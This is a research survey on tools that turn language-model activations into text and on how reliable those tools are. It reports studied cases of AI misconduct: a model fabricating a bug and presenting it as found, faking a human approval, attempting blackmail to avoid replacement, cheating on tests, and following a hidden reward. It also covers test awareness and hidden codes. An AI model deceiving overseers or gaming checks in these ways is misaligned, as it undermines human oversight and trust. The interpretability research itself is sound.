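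For boards, an Activation Oracle has an advantage over an NLA because researchers can ask it about one square at a time. NLA descriptions tend to open with genre and format, so one might say that a board game is in progress without mentioning square D3. Accuracy should also be scored per square and compared with always guessing that square's most common state, because a tool that is right about 99% of squares would get all 64 right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

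## Can a verbalizer report emotional and evaluative states?

A lens can name an emotion or an evaluation more easily than it can name the layout of a board, because English has words like "panic", "fake" and "unsafe". But a single word like "afraid" may not show how strong the fear is, whether it is mixed with relief, what it is about or whose it is. The word would fit both a user hiding from a burglar and a model that has noticed an overdose in a cheerful message.

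An emotional state here means an internal representation of an emotion concept that affects what the model writes. An evaluative state is an assessment, such as "this is fake". These experiments don't address whether models feel anything.

Suppose a verbalizer produces "desperate" while a model reads about an eviction. The word may describe a state that will influence what the model does next, or only the topic of the text. The second possibility is close to text inversion, and it is hard to rule out because emotional states mostly occur in emotional texts. The most useful experiments change the state while keeping the text the same, or find a state that the text's theme wouldn't suggest.

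### Panic in a fabricated bug report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's core code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything related to deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readout while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and making another honest attempt to find one.

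The timing rules out simple copying. But the model was about to fake something, so "fake" could be part of the plan rather than a judgment about it. "Panic" is harder to explain that way, but it is a single word read out at one comma, and it doesn't convey what the panic is about. The example also includes no intervention, so it can't show whether the state contributed to the decision.

In another transcript, Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve its action and then treated the approval as a human's. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" when it took the action. These words are apt, but a reader would need the transcript to know whether "unsafe" referred to the action or to the false approval.

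### Emotion concepts as directions

To study such states more systematically, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted a direction for each of 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, without using the word itself or any direct synonym.
2. The researchers averaged the activations from each story's 50th token onward, then averaged over the stories for that emotion.
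3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations.

Although the stories avoided the emotion words, many of the resulting vectors are close to those words. Under the logit lens, the vector for "desperate" gives "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the one for "sad" gives "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The vector for "calm" is less clear, giving "relax" but also "thought" and "amusing".

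A single word doesn't show how strong an emotion is or how it relates to others. The two main axes of variation among the emotion vectors roughly match human ratings of pleasantness and intensity, and account for 26% and 15% of the variation. The model's activations along these vectors also vary in strength. In one test, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, though the user expressed only relief.

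A verbalizer also has to attribute the emotion to the right person. When a text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in later layers. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. These directions were much the same whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or two generic characters. They resemble the two formats that Bogdan and Lindsey found for character traits, and they create the same risk of naming the right emotion but the wrong person.

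The token's position also matters. On eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message barely correlated with their activity at the start of the assistant's turn (0.11). Their activity at the start of the assistant's turn predicted the emotional content of the reply well (a correlation of 0.87).

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion even when it isn't relevant at that moment. Their classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the character was hiding it. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The emotion vectors seem instead to track whatever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. If a verbalizer reads one activation and writes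 "the model is desperate", a safer interpretation is that desperation is relevant at that token.

### What the emotion vectors do

Steering with these vectors can change a model's behavior. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant discovered that another AI would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario, because the final version recognized it as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In another scenario, the model had to sum lists faster than ordinary code can. It could cheat with a formula that worked for the test lists but not for lists in general.

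The table shows how often the model attempted blackmail or cheated. The steering vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

When the researchers steered the model toward desperation on the list task, it cheated without any sign of emotion in its text. Steering it away from calm also made it cheat, but it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." An emotion representation can therefore influence what a model does without affecting its tone, and a verbalizer that reported only the tone of the text would miss it.

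A coarse label such as "a negative emotion" would be a poor guide to what the model will do, because steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail. The degree of emotion also matters. Mild steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten to reveal.

The same vectors also affect which activities the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector at an activity's tokens raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

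All of these effects come from states that researchers added, so they don't show how much emotion representations contribute to ordinary behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues also relied on probes and steering, so it's unclear whether a free-text verbalizer would report the same states. The list task would be a good test, because if an NLA described desperation in a steered run whose text showed none, it couldn't have taken the emotion from the text.

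### Writing about experience without the J-space

Claude sometimes describes its own processing in the language of experience. To find out what these descriptions depend on, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, in layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth, while Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 narrated their streams of consciousness. All three models still wrote fluently about their processing, but in a more detached and mechanical way. Another language model scored the text for experiential language, and the score dropped sharply for all three.

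The researchers ran several controls:

- Changes of the same size that didn't target the J-space left the score close to normal.
- When the model wrote stories, the removal lowered their quality only slightly but still reduced the experiential language in them.
- Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens caused about a third of the drop, while disabling random heads from the same layers caused essentially none.

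The removal had the same effect on descriptions of other people. When the model had to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, its description was still detailed but read more like a log of events. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. The experiment doesn't show that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

It also does little to distinguish between the two readings of a verbalizer's output. Before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58% of position-layer combinations, and "feeling" at 17%. The model was much less likely to write these words next, so the lens wasn't just predicting the text. But the model was prompted to write a stream of consciousness, and thinking and feeling are the obvious themes for one.

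### Keeping the text the same

The Tylenol message gives a clearer separation because its theme is relief. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. They compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |
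| Base model | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

Both models read the same words and then gave similar answers, so the theme of the text can't explain why only the assistant's readout contained a safety assessment. The readout could still be an early trace of the warning the assistant was about to write. That would also be a state of the model, but more a plan for a reply than an evaluation of the dose.

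The oracle lens described the overdose more fully. When applied to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the start of the user's next sentence, it produced "this dosage be toxic and" and "that's dangerous!" The first phrase identifies the dosage as what is being evaluated, which "unsafe" alone doesn't do.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the two models by having each copy a sentence while trying not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readout anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials with the assistant and 30% with the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% and 17%. Neither appeared in either model when the models were told to think about the concept.

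Both models copied the sentence perfectly, so "damn" didn't come from differences in what they wrote. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that it is an appraisal of the failure, but the model may instead be responding to the instruction itself. Comparing successful and failed suppression could help distinguish these explanations, but there were almost no successes.

A model may also not state its evaluation. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then began the model's answer with the option it didn't prefer. Right after the choice, the J-lens showed "BUT", which marks an objection but doesn't convey what the objection is. "BUT" appeared much more strongly than in the base model or when the answer began with a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 went on to argue for the option it had been given.

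A readout can also come from training documents. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the model was given an ordinary request for a program that checks credit card numbers, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's readout was unremarkable. However, these words already appeared in a version of the model that had trained on documents about cheating but hadn't yet practiced it, so they may reflect the subject of those documents as much as an intention to deceive.

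Sarcasm is a useful test because the wording can be positive when the evaluation is negative. Gong and colleagues used Concept Lens to compare sincere and sarcastic wording, and its readout included "irony". This suggests that a readout can reflect more than the surface sentiment of the words. But a careful reader could also recognize the sarcasm from the text, and Concept Lens uses the prompt to propose its phrases, so the comparison doesn't show that the label came from the activation alone. The label also doesn't identify who is being sarcastic or about what.

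### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model's belief that it is in a test is an evaluation of its whole situation, and there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether NLA descriptions changed in the same direction.

They took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A transcript counted as "aware" if a grading model found awareness of a test in at least one description. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But with 50 chances per transcript, small error rates add up. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript would be

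$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1% and about 40% when $p$ is 1%.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The NLA measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it was in a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were about designing evaluations, a mistake one would expect if the NLA were reporting the topic of the text. Some of the descriptions that counted as test awareness only named a benchmark, such as "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A model could recognize an exam question without believing that it is being tested, since a user could paste one in to get help.

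In the second comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. This comparison can't separate the two readings, because rewriting the prompts also removes the features that make them look like an exam.

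The third comparison kept the prompts the same and steered the model. The steering vectors were the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt. Adding them raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. Of the three comparisons, this one best separates the readings, because the change didn't start in the prompt. But the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected what they added. The comparison shows that an NLA can report awareness of a test that the prompt doesn't supply, but it is weaker evidence about what the model believes without steering.

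Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks the model's belief that it is in a test but isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model holds that belief 20% of the time. In a blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was in a test. The NLA descriptions didn't mention a test even next to those statements. That counts against the idea that the NLA just summarizes nearby text, but it also shows that the NLA can miss a belief the model has just expressed.

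In a similar blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-lens readout early in the prompt. To remove the model's belief that the scenario was fake, Gurnee and colleagues took out the directions for 28 such tokens. They ran the model 180 times with this change and 180 times without it. With the change, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

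Some of the fall to 3% may have occurred because the model lost words it needed to express the suspicion, since the removed directions included those for "scenario" and "testing". The blackmail is harder to explain that way, because the model reasoned as if the shutdown were real once the directions were removed. The words in the readout therefore corresponded to something that affected its decisions. In most of these runs, the model still refused to blackmail, on the grounds that it is wrong.

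### Turning a reward into a penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an evaluation in an NLA description affects what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The NLA descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers and to the model's suspicion that this was an alignment test.

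The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the token that closes the reward code. As in the rhyme experiment, they used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activation at that token. They averaged the change over five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times. The change shifted the model's answers from even to odd more than a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

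The edit didn't specify odd or even as the answer, so it couldn't have worked by promoting a word, as the "mouse" edit might have. The prompt also stayed the same. This is good evidence that the difference between "rewarded" and "penalized" in the description matches a difference the model uses.

It is less clear that the model came to represent a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, and the model gives one whenever no reward is present, so an edit that only weakened the reward would have the same effect as one that reversed it. A random vector doesn't rule this out, because it would be unlikely to weaken the reward specifically. A better test would ask for any whole number. If the edit only removed the reward, the model should return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers, but if the model now represents a penalty, it should avoid even ones.

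## When a description is vague or wrong, what has failed?

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer that reads the activation at the end of the sentence might write only "an award ceremony was held". The host could be missing for four reasons, each with its own check:

| What may have failed | How to check |
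|---|---|
| The activation doesn't contain the host | Fit a probe for the host, and try other layers and positions |
| The activation contains the host, but the verbalizer can't decode it | Compare the verbalizer with a probe on the same activations |
| The verbalizer can decode the host, but its text is too short or loose to convey it | Allow a longer answer, sample several answers, or offer a choice of hosts |
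| The text conveys the host, but the grader misses it | Give the grader a description that is known to be correct |

The description left out "Carl Reiner" even though the name is easy to write. Researchers need to rule out such ordinary failures before concluding that language can't express a model's state.

We can't tell from a score alone why a description is vague or wrong. During training, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the relevant information may be absent from the activation, that it may be hard to verbalize even for a perfect verbalizer, or that the evaluation may be noisy.

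### Is the information in the activation?

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) calls it a storage gap when the activation lacks the content, and a readout gap when the activation has the content but the description leaves it out. To tell them apart, Dingeto fitted probes to the activations that a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B describes. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about the text with about 6% accuracy and its general topic with about 18%. Accuracy on the specific facts barely changed across layers 16 to 27. So when this NLA gets a name or a date wrong, the activation may often not contain the right one.

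A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the information may be in another layer. When the NLA made a false claim, the logit lens ranked the true value in its top 50 tokens 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, but 10.1% of the time six layers later.

The choice of layer can decide whether an audit succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training). Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models and their biases. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the reward models. An auditor who had only the later layer might have wrongly concluded that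 the motive could not be verbalized.

The number of activations an oracle reads also matters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether an oracle could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's average score out of 5 rose from 1.26 with only the last token's activation to 1.94 with 20 tokens and 2.10 with 50. With 20 tokens, it did about as well as Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The reason for changing approach seems to be spread over many activations, so any one of them may support only a vague description.

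### Can the verbalizer decode it?

If a probe succeeds where the verbalizer fails, the activation contains the information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint. Running each model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused its answer. For both models tested, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

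Replacing the NLA with the logit lens or an Activation Oracle didn't help much. However, the oracle always received the same request, "Describe this text." It might have done better if asked about the hint.

Dingeto found the same kind of gap in small models trained on made-up stories, where every fact is known. Probes read some details with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

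Dingeto then trained the models themselves to keep chosen details easy for a probe to read. New verbalizers for these models stated the details correctly almost every time. The same method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. A probe could detect the chosen words almost perfectly, but only about 45% of the words the verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6% without this training. The chosen words were all ordinary, so a verbalizer can fail to convey information that is present and easy to name.

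### Is the text too loose to convey it?

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the public oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. A grader rated 49% of 77 answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic.

The oracle can decode information that a vague answer leaves out. Given four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time. A language model that received only the same few words of text did so 47% of the time. This suggests that the oracle had decoded more than its free answers conveyed, but the difference amounts to only three of the 15 questions.

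Offering choices also makes guessing easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to put more weight on what an NLA mentions unprompted. Simply rewording a question changed the scores of their own question-answering oracles by up to 10 percentage points. When they asked why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, the oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

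Repeated sampling is an easy way to find unreliable answers. In one Taboo test from *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accepting an answer only when at least 80% of samples agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, though only 19% of cases met that threshold. But repeated sampling won't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

### Does the grader recognize a correct description?

Researchers can check a grader by giving it information that should be enough for a perfect score. Denamganaï had the grader, a language model, pick the true account of a conversation from a list that also contained eight false versions, each with one or two altered claims. Denamganaï scaled the results so that 0% was the grader's score with a mismatched description and 100% was a perfect score. With NLA descriptions, the grader scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the conversation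 itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The grader could do the task, so the descriptions lacked the details it needed.

The same check can show that a low score is better than it looks. Zhao and colleagues tested whether text recovered from activations showed which category of harm a request belonged to. Their method scored 0.78, but the original requests scored only 0.85, so there was little room for improvement.

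Sometimes an oracle decodes a good deal of information that the scoring rule misses. In one test, the original oracle had to say whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. It nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. *Building Better Activation Oracles* instead compared how strongly the oracle favored "Yes" over "No" in each case, which gave an AUC of 0.83, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

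A grader's rubric also reflects assumptions about what counts as evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused a grader from earlier audits, it gave too little credit to reports whose evidence for the hidden motive came from the model's activations instead of its training data. They rewrote the rubric and adjusted it until the grader's scores matched human grades on 22 reports.

### Right answers that come from the text

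A verbalizer can also be right through text inversion, which an Activation Oracle's training on neighboring tokens makes easy.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a case in which a model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, then wrote "Wait". The researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead, and gave the oracle activations only from the few tokens around "Wait", which were the same in both versions. The oracle correctly changed its explanation from algebraic identities to digit checking. However, it may have recovered the words "units digit", which came right before those tokens, rather than the model's reason for hesitating. Every correct update in this experiment restated a keyword from the text just before.

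The researchers then used three tasks where nearby text couldn't supply the answer. The oracle did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on all three:

- When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, it kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.
- It couldn't reliably tell when a user's preference had changed the model's answer if the model's reasoning never mentioned the user.
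- It couldn't identify what was missing from a problem, such as the length and width of a pool. When identical text came from complete and incomplete problems, it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

These failures may have different causes. Some of the arithmetic was hard, so the model may not have computed the answer yet. Yes-or-no scoring can hide a success in tests like the one on user preferences. For the incomplete problems, no probe had shown that the model detected anything missing, so the activations may not have contained that information.

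There is also evidence that the oracles use more information than the text contains. The researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, which hardly changed what it wrote. The oracle detected the change, but a language model given the text did not.

What an oracle learned in training can also be mistaken for information from the activations. The public oracles for Qwen3 are copies of Qwen3, which has learned facts about topics censored in China but normally doesn't state them. On some of these topics, the oracle's answers revealed more without any activations than with them. The researchers therefore recommend also running every test without activations.

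*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) made a related comparison. It used six sets of questions from earlier tests of verbalizers, such as what currency a country uses. The table shows average accuracy. The text-only model received the original text and the question but no activations.

| Target model | Patchscopes | *LatentQA* | Text-only model |
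|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to turn Llama's activations back into text, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer questions using that text. The copy's average accuracy was again 0.64, so a verbalizer could get these scores by recovering the prompt and answering from information in its own weights. In another experiment, the verbalizer's weights held facts that the target model's did not, and its answers often reflected those facts.

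This shows only that we can't use these questions to determine whether the verbalizers relied on the text alone. A better test keeps the text the same and changes the state, as Torrielli and colleagues did when they gave an NLA the same message from models with different secret words.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to solve the problem in training. A language model splits the target model's reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from the target model's activations on that text. Oracles trained this way were modestly but significantly less vague and less prone to make things up. Giving them activations from several layers at once brought no substantial gain.

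The work also includes AObench, a set of tests for oracles. One checks whether an oracle's answers change when the same tokens appear in different contexts. An oracle that only reconstructed the text of those tokens couldn't pass this test. Others cover missing information, changes of mind and invented details. The researchers warn that language models are poor at judging vagueness, so people still need to read the oracles' answers.

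### Which claims in an NLA description are reliable?

The NLA for Opus 4.6 described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that doesn't appear in it. It is typical for a description to get the topic right but a detail wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the text.

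NLAs are likely to describe many non-verbal states inaccurately. A report of who did what to whom, or of how many characters are on a line, depends on the kind of detail that NLAs tend to get wrong.

True claims were also more likely to recur in descriptions of neighboring tokens. Recurrence is a useful check, but it has exceptions. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B often wrote "book" for models with other secrets, and a habitual error like that would pass the check. A true claim can also occur only once, as when signs of deception appeared only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its own answer instead of the tool's.

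Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Removing a true claim should make the activation harder to rebuild, and on average, removing true claims did hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the results for individual descriptions were very noisy.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found even more confabulation in the four public NLAs. The preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

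The descriptions were still informative, since a model that read only the description could choose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The count of unsupported claims also includes accurate reports of anything the text doesn't state or imply. For example, an NLA's correct report that a model planned to end a line with "rabbit" could count as unsupported. So the share of unsupported claims, 76% to 93%, isn't the share that are false about the activation.

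It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude's NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

### What does an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 mean?

An FVE of 0.75 means the reconstruction's squared error is a quarter of the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. The square root of a quarter is a half, so the reconstruction is typically about half as far from the real activation as the mean is. This score doesn't mean the description contains 75% of the information or that 75% of its sentences are true.

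The missing 25% depends partly on training and on the length of the descriptions, so it doesn't measure what language can't express either. Training raised the FVE for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. The language was the same throughout, so more than half of the variance missing at the start must have been due to the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the final figure depends partly on when they stopped. The descriptions are also limited to about 500 tokens.

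Some of the missing share may even be content that the description does express. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows it to east or west rules out half the options. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before, and the description gets no credit for the options it ruled out.

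Variance is also a poor guide to importance. The J-space accounts for so little variance that an NLA could in principle omit it entirely and still have an FVE of 0.9.

High scores don't prove that individual sentences are true either. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the public Qwen NLA with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the reconstruction score. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. But the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic, and a wrong name barely lowers it.

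Denamganaï proves a general version of the earlier worry about roles written backwards. Any consistent change in what the words mean leaves every reconstruction score the same if the reconstructor undoes it. So even the highest score can't guarantee what a reader will learn.

### Do paraphrases rule out a hidden code?

An NLA could also hide information in its wording, such as in the order of its sentences or an odd synonym. To test for this, researchers reword the description without changing its meaning and check whether the reconstructor still works.

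Paraphrasing, translating or shuffling the descriptions from Claude's NLAs lowered FVE only a little, and the loss didn't grow during training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered FVE much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these larger drops as clear evidence of a code, because the changes also remove information.

Dingeto ran similar tests on the public Qwen NLA:

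| Change to the description | Share of reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

These results make it unlikely that much of the information is in the exact wording, but they don't rule out a code in which words have the wrong meanings. For example, if "market" always stands for a forest, the French word for market can stand for a forest too.

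Codes like this appeared in Dingeto's small models. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the description put Mia at a market with a mirror. The description still scored 0.94, and changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor relied on the false words.

A second reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can detect such codes. In Dingeto's experiments, both reconstructors relied on the true details, but the original relied on 53% to 89% of the coded details and the independent one on only 8% to 23%.

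Denamganaï tried a similar exchange with the public NLAs for Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's own reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at using Qwen's descriptions to identify true accounts. Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage on Gemma's descriptions, which suggests a few private conventions. But every combination was poor at telling true accounts from false ones, so private conventions don't explain most of the problem.

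### Training for fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA to reward descriptions like "east or west". Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from an activation pointing north or one pointing east, "east or west" rules out north. Flow-NLA therefore rewards the description, even though it wouldn't improve a single guess made from the text alone.

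The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that the same researchers trained. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text answered correctly from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
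| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The descriptions became more reliable and stayed about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported. This is expected because the new reward still depends on recovering the activation, not on whether each claim is true.

Zhao and colleagues separate reading the activation from answering questions about it. One model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text alone. If the answer is missing the host's name, the second model failed if the name is in the text, and otherwise the problem came earlier. Further training rewards the first model for text that preserves the topic, details, names and numbers of the original.

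In a test on one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, the method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three other trained verbalizers. But it gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving the name out.

The further training also lost information. The method got the patient's sex right 96% of the time before it and 70% afterwards, the same as a model that guessed without any information. Both versions read activations from the same layer, so the information was still available, but the first model had stopped writing it in a usable form.

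This approach is designed to recover the original text, so it is text inversion. It can make a verbalizer's description of that text more trustworthy, but its training doesn't reward the verbalizer for describing a state that the text doesn't reveal.

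## How can a description be tested when the state has no agreed name?

A program can score descriptions of a Taboo model's state. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted a hit when the secret appeared as a whole word, so "dancer" did not match "dance". Word matching would be unreliable for a model that represents that a customer is about to lose patience. "Close to giving up on us" is a good description but lacks the keyword "patience", while "has endless patience" contains it but describes the opposite state.

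Word matching can also be too generous. In the tests that Li and colleagues repeated, an output of up to 20 tokens counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of those outputs contained the answer.

A grader that compares meanings can handle synonyms, but it needs a reference description. Nobody can write one for a state they can't identify. Researchers may still be able to find which inputs produce the state and what changes when they alter it. Most alternatives to word matching rely on facts like these.

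### Four tests that need no expected word

| Test | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation from the text | The text contains information that helps the reconstructor identify the activation | Whether the claims are true as a person would read them |
| Predict behavior on new inputs | The description helps someone anticipate what the model does | Whether the information came from the activation, and whether a different description would predict equally well |
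| Edit the text and steer the model | The edit corresponds to a change that affects the output | Whether the model normally uses that state, or the edit just promotes a word |
| Pick the true state from several candidates | The description separates the true account from those particular rivals | Anything the rivals don't differ on |

Rebuilding the activation from its description is the easiest test to run on an unnamed state because it doesn't require a known correct description. But the FVE, which measures how well the activation is rebuilt, is a poor guide to whether the description's claims are true. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one NLA started from implausible descriptions and another from ordinary ones. After training, their FVEs were 0.68 and 0.70, but a grader judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. With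 an unnamed state, a reader may not know what a plausible description would look like.

If descriptions are scored by how well they predict a model's behavior, a correct description gets credit however it is worded. Zhong and Muhamed (2026) used this kind of scoring in *Pando* on 720 models with hidden decision-tree rules, which are branching sequences of questions that end in a decision. An agent received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's decisions on new cases.

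When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that reads internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that use gradients to estimate which parts of the input matter improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Without the comparison to plain questioning, a tool could seem useful for revealing information the model would have given anyway.

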